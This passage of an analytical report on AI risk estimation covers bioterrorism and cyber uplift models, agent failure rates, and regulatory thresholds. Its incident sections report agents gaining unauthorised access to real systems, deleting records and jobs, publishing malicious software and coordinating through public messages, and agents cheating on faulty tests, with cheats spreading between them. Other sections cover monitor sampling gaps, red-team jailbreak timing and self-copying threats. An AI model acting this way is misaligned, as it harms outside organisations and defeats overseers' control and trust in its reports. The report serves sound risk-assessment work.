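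An earlier and much smaller experiment also found no uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. If so, the baseline p is higher than assessors assume, and each additional attacker adds more to the expected number of attacks, whatever the uplift.

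### GovAI's conversion from test results to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, goes the whole way from a trial result to an expected number of deaths. It covers one threat, an individual or a group of up to five who build a virus and cause an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model has six factors:

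expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could build a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid arrest.
- R is the share who would actually try in a given year, meaning at least one month of effort.
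- E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

In the general formula, A × R is the number of attempts a year, and L × O × E is the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. With AI's help, the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a virus-building protocol within three months rises by 10 percentage points, and a panel of security experts gives graduates' attack plans an average score of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The table uses Righetti's central values and multiplies them together in the last column.

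| Group | People (A) | Laboratory success (L) | Real-world success (O) | Would try, per million a year (R) | Releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs, today | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0060 |
| Biology PhDs, with AI | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates, today | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 0.0016 |
| Science graduates, with AI | 20 million | 11% | 26% | 0.06 | 0.0343 |
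| Others, today | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Others, with AI | 200 million | 1% | 26% | 0.02 | 0.0104 |

(Righetti's own tables label O as the share who would be caught, but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

The totals are 0.008 releases a year today and 0.057 with AI. Righetti puts E at 20%, which gives an annual chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's simulations, which vary every factor over its plausible range, give similar figures of 0.15% and 1.05%. In those simulations, the number of people able to build a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try.

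The AI scenario also changes who causes most of the releases. PhDs account for about three-quarters of releases today but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%. An assessor who counted only specialists would therefore capture most of today's risk but miss most of the risk in the AI scenario.

The headline result is a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, the 12,000 additional deaths are worth about $100 billion. The death figures are medians across the simulations, but a decision-maker who wants the expected number of deaths should use the mean. Righetti's 90% ranges are 146 to 35,000 deaths today and 1,200 to 305,000 with AI. If the results are roughly log-normal, the means are about four times the medians, and the increase is closer to 50,000 deaths a year than 12,000.

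In a second scenario, AI also helps find a more dangerous virus. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths reaches 52,000, because Righetti assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### Sensitivity to the number of attempts

R, the share of people who would try, is among the least certain of the six factors. Righetti approaches it in four ways.

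| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year |
|---|---|
| Past attempts at chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism | About 0.01 (science graduates) |
| Comparison with other rare violence, such as attempts on US presidents | About 0.1 |
| People with extreme beliefs, times the share who act on such beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters | At most 0.01 to 100 (science graduates) |

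Righetti estimates 0.03 for science graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The published record may miss most attempts. Public sources list about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

The rate depends as much on the choice of population as on the count of cases. Righetti gets the 0.1 in the second row from 32 attempts on US presidents per 400 million person-years. The whole American population has accumulated nearly 20 billion person-years since the Second World War, so the 400 million must refer to a much narrower group. Using the whole population would make the rate about fifty times lower.

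Because the model multiplies its factors, an error in R produces a proportional error in the result. In the AI scenario, a tenfold increase in the attempt rate among science graduates alone would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.1% to about 7%, while a tenfold decrease would lower it to 0.5%. Righetti also raised the two main factors for this group from their present values, first separately and then together. Raising only laboratory success, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the attempt rate, to one per million, left them below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

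The headline scenario already includes this interaction. Righetti doubles the attempt rate for everyone except PhDs, reasoning that more people might try if they knew AI improved their chances. Without that doubling, the annual chance of an epidemic, based on the table's figures, would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%. Nearly half of the increase therefore depends on an assumption that uplift trials cannot test.

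Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own values. Their median estimate for the AI scenario was 0.6% a year, with 8,000 deaths. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

The laboratory trial described above provides initial evidence about one input. Righetti's scenario requires a gain of 10 percentage points, and the trial's results are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 7 points from mid-2025 models. The comparison is approximate because the trial's tasks and participants did not exactly match those in Righetti's definition. But it suggests that those models had not passed the scenario's laboratory test, even though Opus 4 did well in the planning trial.

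### An attacker's time as the unit

Righetti's AI scenarios leave out safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) include them by measuring how much of an attacker's time they use up. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with less than $30,000 to spend.

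The method rests on two curves. The time-cost curve, s(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The "willingness to pay" distribution, f(t), gives the share of attackers who would spend that long before giving up. With N now standing for the number of attempts a year, the calculation amounts to

expected harm per year = N × D × Σ f(t) s(t)

The developer works this out for a world without its assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with safeguards. It reports the risk as the difference between the first and third cases. The world without its assistant still includes other developers' models, so the reported figure is the marginal risk the assistant adds to the existing market.

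To measure the effect of safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. It uses a separate test to estimate how much time an attacker would lose to account bans. An attacker who is willing to spend three months and loses one to jailbreaking has only two left to work on the weapon, so the developer shifts the time-cost curve to account for the lost time.

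An example with invented numbers shows how the pieces combine.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | With it, no safeguards | With it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 35% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 15% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Average over all attempts | | 1.85% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds 0.42 successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.19, so the safeguards remove more than half of the added risk. Suppose the assistant's reputation draws in another ten attempts a year. The protected assistant then leads to 0.74 successes a year in total, which is 0.56 more than without the assistant. This increase is larger than the 0.42 that the unprotected assistant adds with the original ten attempts.

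Clymer and colleagues use the same willingness distribution before and after deployment, so a developer who followed their steps and also kept N fixed would miss this effect entirely. They do recognise that safeguards may weaken as the pool of adversaries grows. The developer in their example keeps the red team working after release and must act before the estimated risk crosses the threshold, based on a one-month forecast. The month stands for however long the developer needs to react. To be conservative, the forecast has to allow for new attackers within that month as well as new jailbreaks.

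Assessors also can't use a count of attempts from one of these models in the other without adjusting it. Clymer and colleagues count a project as an attempt if it lasts more than two weeks, while Righetti requires at least a month. Righetti estimates that about half of attackers drop out each time the required time doubles. By that estimate, about twice as many projects would count as attempts under the two-week threshold as under the one-month threshold, and the average attempt would be less likely to succeed.

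### Cyberattacks: success, volume and targets

No terrorist attack has caused an epidemic of the size that Righetti models, so estimates for biology rely on comparisons with other crimes. Cyberattacks happen every day, so assessors can start from a record of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and method, such as ransomware from mid-level criminals or the disruption of infrastructure by more capable ones. Each model estimates economic damage in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

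The researchers distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift raises the chance that an attack succeeds. Volume uplift raises the number of attacks, through either more attackers or more attempts by each. Target uplift lets attackers go after larger, richer or better-defended victims, which raises the damage per successful attack. Anthropic's planning trial and the laboratory studies concern only efficacy uplift.

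To build each model, the team first estimated the risk with little or no AI use from threat intelligence and past cases. They divided the attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assigned a probability to each step. They then asked how each factor would change for an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, the team used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for every factor many thousands of times, to produce a range of outcomes instead of a single figure.

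The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with little or no AI use. Systems able to solve every benchmark task would raise it significantly further. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and greater damage all contributed, in proportions that differed between scenarios, and no single factor dominated. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers.

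Invented numbers for a ransomware scenario show how much an efficacy study would miss if all four factors grew.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
| Expected damage a year | $100 million | $378 million | 3.8 |

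A perfect study of success rates would measure an uplift of 1.4 times, while total damage rises nearly fourfold. The number of attacks grows by a factor of 2.25, which adds more to the total than the changes in success rate and damage per success combined.

Experts also find volume the hardest part to estimate. Murray and colleagues report that the nine experts disagreed far more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. In the invented example, suppose that each quantity could be off by a factor of three in either direction and the chance of success by a factor of 1.5, with independent errors. Expected damage would then range from about $54 million to $2.6 billion. If only the chance of success were uncertain, it would range from about $250 million to $570 million.

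Using language models as experts makes the problem worse. Their estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities showed significantly less uplift and less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues call these lower estimates "more conservative", but in a risk assessment a conservative bound on volume should be a high one. Eight of the nine scenarios have no panel of human experts to correct a low figure. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

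### The autumn 2026 attacks as a check

One reason to publish numbers is that events can contradict them. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly figures for real harm show no effect, its makers know they should review it.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, which in the risk models' terms is mainly volume uplift.

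According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose at least eightfold, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

These figures are consistent with the models' prediction of more attacks, but they can't confirm the size of any predicted effect. The models forecast dollars of damage per year in particular scenarios, while the Japanese figure counts reports of every kind of unauthorised access. An eightfold rise could come from eight times as many attackers, or from twice as many attackers who each make twice as many attempts with twice the success rate. Reports also arrive after the breaches they describe, sometimes in batches, and sixteen days is a short period. Nobody has established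 what share of the increase AI caused.

One intrusion can also produce many reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. If each customer filed a report, one attack would add about 200 to the regulator's count. An assessor who treated those reports as separate attempts would greatly overstate the number of attacks and understate the damage from each.

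The same cases support the idea that AI raises the number of attempts per attacker. Anthropic describes individuals who sustained campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required many skilled operators. One criminal collected login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used agents that automatically rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it. These cases show what one attacker can now do, but they can't be used to estimate an average for k, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they aren't typical.

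### Whether wide access creates new attackers

There is a strong argument that a model's popularity hardly matters for biological risk, because few people want to start an epidemic. If Righetti's attempt rates apply equally to people who would fail, fewer than three people a year worldwide spend a month or more trying. Even a vivid demonstration of what a virus can do may not change this. Righetti cites research that found no sign that COVID-19 had made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

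The number of people who attempt an attack is not fixed. Somebody who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than somebody who expects three months and a 20% chance. Violence can also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, and people with no connection to an organised group carried out half of them. The historical rate would have been a poor forecast for those years.

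Both sides are partly right, because popularity affects the number of attackers mainly through access. Suppose 5% of would-be attackers can use a capable model. If a price cut or general release raises that to 50%, the number of AI-assisted attackers grows tenfold without anyone becoming more violent. A further rise from 50% to 60% increases the number by only a fifth. Growth in a service that is already cheap and available almost everywhere is therefore a poor indicator of biological risk, while the first wide release of a new capability may be a good one. That distinction would disappear if people could download models of similar ability.

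For a rare, ideological crime such as bioterrorism, an assessor can reasonably start from a number of attackers that doesn't depend on how much a model is used. The assessor still needs to allow for that number to grow. Righetti's doubling is a sensible case to include, but nobody has the evidence to treat it as an upper limit.

Cybercrime is different because most of it is a business. When attacks cost less, some that were not worth the effort become profitable, and people who lacked the skill can start carrying them out. The British agency's description of cheaper and more persistent attacks fits this pattern. A cyber risk assessment will probably be too low if it assumes that the number of attackers and attempts stays constant as AI gets cheaper. The developer can't get these numbers from its own customer list either. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker ran further intrusions for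 about three weeks on an API key stolen from a victim, so the account behind the traffic belonged to a legitimate business.

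## Counting agent actions instead of conversations

Even a customer account that nobody has stolen can produce far more activity than a count of users or conversations shows. When someone asks an AI agent to repair a program, the agent may start other agents to share the work. The provider still counts one user and one conversation, whether the agents take five actions or five thousand. For agents, a better measure of exposure is the number of actions, or the number of tasks if the assessor also knows how many actions a task takes.

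There is little public data on the growth of agent use. No developer appears to publish a regular count of agent actions, tasks or agents running in parallel, so outsiders can't check claims such as Anthropic's that external use is lower in volume than its own. The closest proxy is API traffic, which at Google has grown much faster than the number of app users, but it also includes traffic from software that uses no agents. Chat data can't substitute for agent data either, since forecasts from WildChat were weakest for agentic failures.

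The figures from inside the laboratories are snapshots. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its production software. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from safety tests, training and sub-agents for signs of internet access. In each of the seven test runs that most worried the company, a single agent worked actively for between about 10 and 34 hours.

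### How a small rate compounds over a task

Write q for the failure rate per action and n for the number of actions in a task. If actions fail independently, the chance that a task contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This applies the at-least-one formula from the first section within a single task. Suppose one action in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, a task takes 500 actions, and a user starts 20 tasks a day.

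| Amount of use | Agent actions | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| One task | 500 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| One user for a day | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| One user for 30 days | 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000 users for a day | 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

If each user then starts twice as many tasks and each task takes twice as many actions, failures quadruple without a single new customer.

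Independence is a poor assumption here, because an agent that has taken one bad step is likely to take more in the same direction. Suppose the average is still one bad action in 100,000, but bad actions come in runs of 50. Then only one task in 10,000 contains any, instead of one in 200. The thousand users' agents still take 100 bad actions a day, but in two tasks rather than about a hundred. This clustering leaves the total harm unchanged if each bad action deletes another file, but cuts it by a factor of 50 if the first bad action in a task does all the damage.

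Clustering also makes the failure rate harder to measure. A test of 1,000 tasks, or 500,000 actions, has a 99% chance of containing at least one failure if actions fail independently, but only about a 10% chance if failures cluster in this way. With clustering, an assessor who applied the rule of three to the 500,000 actions would get an upper bound on the failure rate that is far too low.

The failure rate per action, q, may also rise during a long task, because an agent that has tried every permitted route without success has only forbidden ones left. If q starts at one in 100,000 and doubles after every hundred actions, a 500-action task has about a 3% chance of failure instead of 0.5%. An assessor who measured q only on hundred-action tasks would miss the increase.

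### Rates from two sets of real incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs, or test sessions in which a model works on a set task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to a breakdown quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the incidents took place in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

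In one incident, a model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of its 122 runs of a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* gives the number of runs for the two models involved: 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the 19 actions came in a single run by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest came from Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must all have been Mythos 5's. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. (An "action" in this count is a distinct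 piece of conduct, which may take an agent many steps.)

| What is counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic: 6 runs with unauthorised access | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic: 4 incidents, after a wider search | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| AISI: 10 runs with unsanctioned action | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI: 9 runs by Mythos 5 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
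| AISI: 1 run by GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |

The fourth Anthropic incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The first search had found only three incidents, so missing one was a large error in the numerator of the incident rate. The company then scanned the 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

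Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a rate about 2,600 times lower than 1 in 47,000, although the models' behaviour is the same. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The 141,006 runs are much closer to the true exposure, since Anthropic selected them as cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

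Even against that figure, AISI's rate per run is about 1,900 times higher. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody's systems, while AISI counted attempts. AISI's rate would be lower, perhaps much lower, by Anthropic's standard. AISI's rate is also based only on the 122 runs from the one exercise in which its staff noticed a problem, and dividing by all its cyber tests would give a smaller number. AISI is still auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

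The conditions also differed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that its models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, whereas AISI had granted access deliberately. AISI's challenge was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the prompt made it appear impossible to complete within the intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. More than a third of the runs used Mythos 5, which later performed worst in Anthropic's replications. Both organisations had switched off the safeguards that protect public users, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two rates, but neither rate applies to ordinary customers.

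Those replications help to separate how often a dangerous situation arises from how often a model misbehaves once it does, which a single rate combines. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The rate of 1 in 47,000 is therefore probably low more because the situation rarely came up than because the models behaved well in it. If customers began to give agents hard tasks, open internet access and unclear limits, the overall rate could rise steeply with no change in the model.

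The percentages are uncertain. Anthropic stresses that the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It also warns on its research blog that frequencies are only a rough guide when they come from scenarios that researchers sought out because models failed in them.

### When agents copy one another

AISI's ten runs were not independent either. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Treating 43 runs with 9 failures as independent gives an interval of about 11% to 35% for the failure rate, but that interval would be too narrow if a failure in one run helped cause the next.

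An experiment can test this kind of dependence directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to use any trick to pass the test, and to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent that wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

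When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures show that testing agents singly can greatly underestimate how much they cheat in a team. In a team of 16 agents that each have a 7% chance of cheating, about one would cheat per round if they acted independently. But there is a 69% chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round, and if the system accepts that cheat, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next, which brings the second-round average across all teams to about ten. The 7% applies only to tasks with a faulty test, so an assessor would also need to know how common such tasks are.

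Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Each network contained one planted agent that cheated in every round and 64 planted honest ones. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

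Copying can't explain most of the early cheats. Each network had 191 live agents, so 11% is about 21 of them, but only six could see the planted cheat. Another possible cause is seeing teammates fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none who saw an empty record. Vaid also didn't assign cheating neighbours at random, so the gap between 44% and 2% partly reflects conditions that whole groups of agents shared. Both explanations matter to an assessor in much the same way, because a shared obstacle breaks the independence assumption just as copying does.

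The effect varied widely between tasks and models. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. The early experiments all used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid found the same pattern in the other OpenAI models and two small open ones, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The wording of instructions also mattered. When single agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. A company that put such a sentence in its standard instructions would raise the failure rate of all its agents at once.

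Unwanted behaviour also spread between agents in two cases outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs, whose cheats spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. In the second case, agents at OpenAI picked up unwanted behaviour from a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

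*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for estimating the risk of changes to an agent, treats shared memory, budgets and tools as links between agents. Tests of single agents can then only bound the risk of the group, and the bounds may be very wide. If 256 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails can be anywhere from 0.1% to 25.6%, depending on how their failures are related. That range holds only if the tester measured the 1 in 1,000 rate with the shared memory in place, because for a model like GPT-5.6 Luna, the individual rate changes once agents can read one another's work.

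### Whether more attempts make detection likelier

High volume can also make harmful behavior easier to detect. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that a model with a harmful tendency would probably act on it many times, and that many of those attempts would take place where Anthropic monitors. According to the report, the company would probably detect at least one attempt and could then limit the harm. Anthropic applies the argument to its internal use and to harms it could reverse, but not to a model that quietly underperforms on safety research across many tasks.

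Let c be the chance that monitors examine a given attempt and d the chance that they recognise it. After m independent attempts, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − cd)^m

The next table uses three of Anthropic's sampling rates for internal traffic. The 5% rate comes from ai.rud.is. The table assumes that monitors recognise every attempt they examine. The last column adds a hypothetical 1% chance that any single attempt succeeds.

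| Share of attempts examined | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that a success comes before or with the first detection |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 17% |
| 0.2% | About 1,500 | 83% |

The argument works well in the first row, but it requires attempts to be visible and recorded. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic sampled 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which its incidents occurred. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed until July. The January incident went unnoticed until August. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects to the whole argument on these grounds, since Anthropic found the incidents only because events at OpenAI led it to look.

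The size of the gap left by sampling 0.2% again depends on the unit. If the monitor samples whole runs, it had about a 1.4% chance of picking at least one of the seven. If it samples single calls to the model, it has an 86% chance of picking at least one call from a run of 1,000, though that call might look harmless by itself.

Some attempts leave no record. Ai.rud.is describes an agent at Anthropic that started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved, and staff learned of the deletion from the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it. Without logs, c would be zero, and so would the chance of detection, however many attempts such agents made.

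Zhao and colleagues show that if a log records that harm occurred but not at which step, nobody can tell whether stopping the agent earlier would have prevented it. In their tests, leaving out the step raised the highest level of harm that an assessor had to allow for by up to 2.5 times.

Repetition also does little to improve the chance of detection if monitors miss every attempt for the same reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A thousand attempts with the same rationalisation might all go undetected, but the formula treats each as a separate chance of detection. Mowshowitz also doubts that a dangerous tendency would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that developers already see and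 tolerate.

Detecting cheating does not always stop it, either. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated.

Higher volume gives no such protection against a harm where one success is enough, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Doubling the number of attempts per day brings the first detection and the first success sooner by the same factor, so the last column of the table stays the same at any volume.

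When reviewers need time to respond, a higher volume of attempts makes it more likely that one succeeds before they act. Suppose they take a week to act on a detection and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of a success during that week is about 7% with one attempt a day and about 50% with ten. Anthropic handles irreversible harms under a separate claim, which Mowshowitz finds unconvincing for a model that copies itself to outside computers.

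A monitor that can block an action before it takes effect avoids the delay. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. For these harms, an assessor needs to know what share of agent actions such a monitor checks and how often it misses a harmful one. Each miss counts as a failure, and the expected number of misses grows in proportion to the number of harmful actions attempted.

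## User, compute and revenue thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute, the number of users, or company revenue to decide which AI systems need extra scrutiny. None of the laws below counts agent actions. Of these measures, only the number of users reflects how much a system is used, and it doesn't capture most of what agents do.

| Law | Threshold | Who counts | When the duty starts | What follows |
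|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | Over 10^25 operations in training | Developer | Notice within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | 10,000 registered business users in the EU; registered end users (no number) | European Commission | On designation | The same duties |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Service provider | Four months after notice of designation | Risk assessments, yearly audits, data for researchers |
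| China, human-like AI services (draft of December 2025) | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Service provider | On reaching either number | Security assessment |
| South Korea, safety duties | 10^26 operations in training, plus other criteria | Developer | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and management |
| South Korea, foreign companies | 1 trillion won in revenue, 10 billion won from AI services, or 1 million daily users in Korea | Company | After a year that meets any one test | A representative in Korea |
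| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Developer | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two tests | Developer | 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Developer | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 |

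### Training compute in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, on those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* still includes this threshold in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

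Developers can calculate a model's training compute in advance. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, so this duty can begin before anyone has used the model. The developer may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the full duties apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of global turnover, and it can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

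The AI Act's compute threshold is a poor fit for the models of 2026. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run at the threshold at tens of millions of euros, which many companies can now afford. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

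A higher compute threshold would keep the law focused on the most capable models, but it would also release some models from scrutiny regardless of how many people use them. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission chose to review the compute threshold this year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. If those are the criteria in Annex XIII, which include how widely a model is used, the Commission has put them off while it reviews a threshold based only on compute.

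### Reach in Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must consider, two of which concern use. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU. The other is the number of registered end users. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act with that year's changes, shows no change to either criterion.

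Crossing the threshold of 10,000 business users creates only a presumption about reach, which is one of seven criteria, so a model with 50,000 business users has no special duties until the Commission designates it. The threshold is also a weak measure of exposure, because a sole trader who asks for a logo counts as much as a bank that offers the model to 20 million customers. A model can also be "available" to a business that hardly ever uses it. The annex sets no threshold for the number of end users, which is closer to what an assessor needs.

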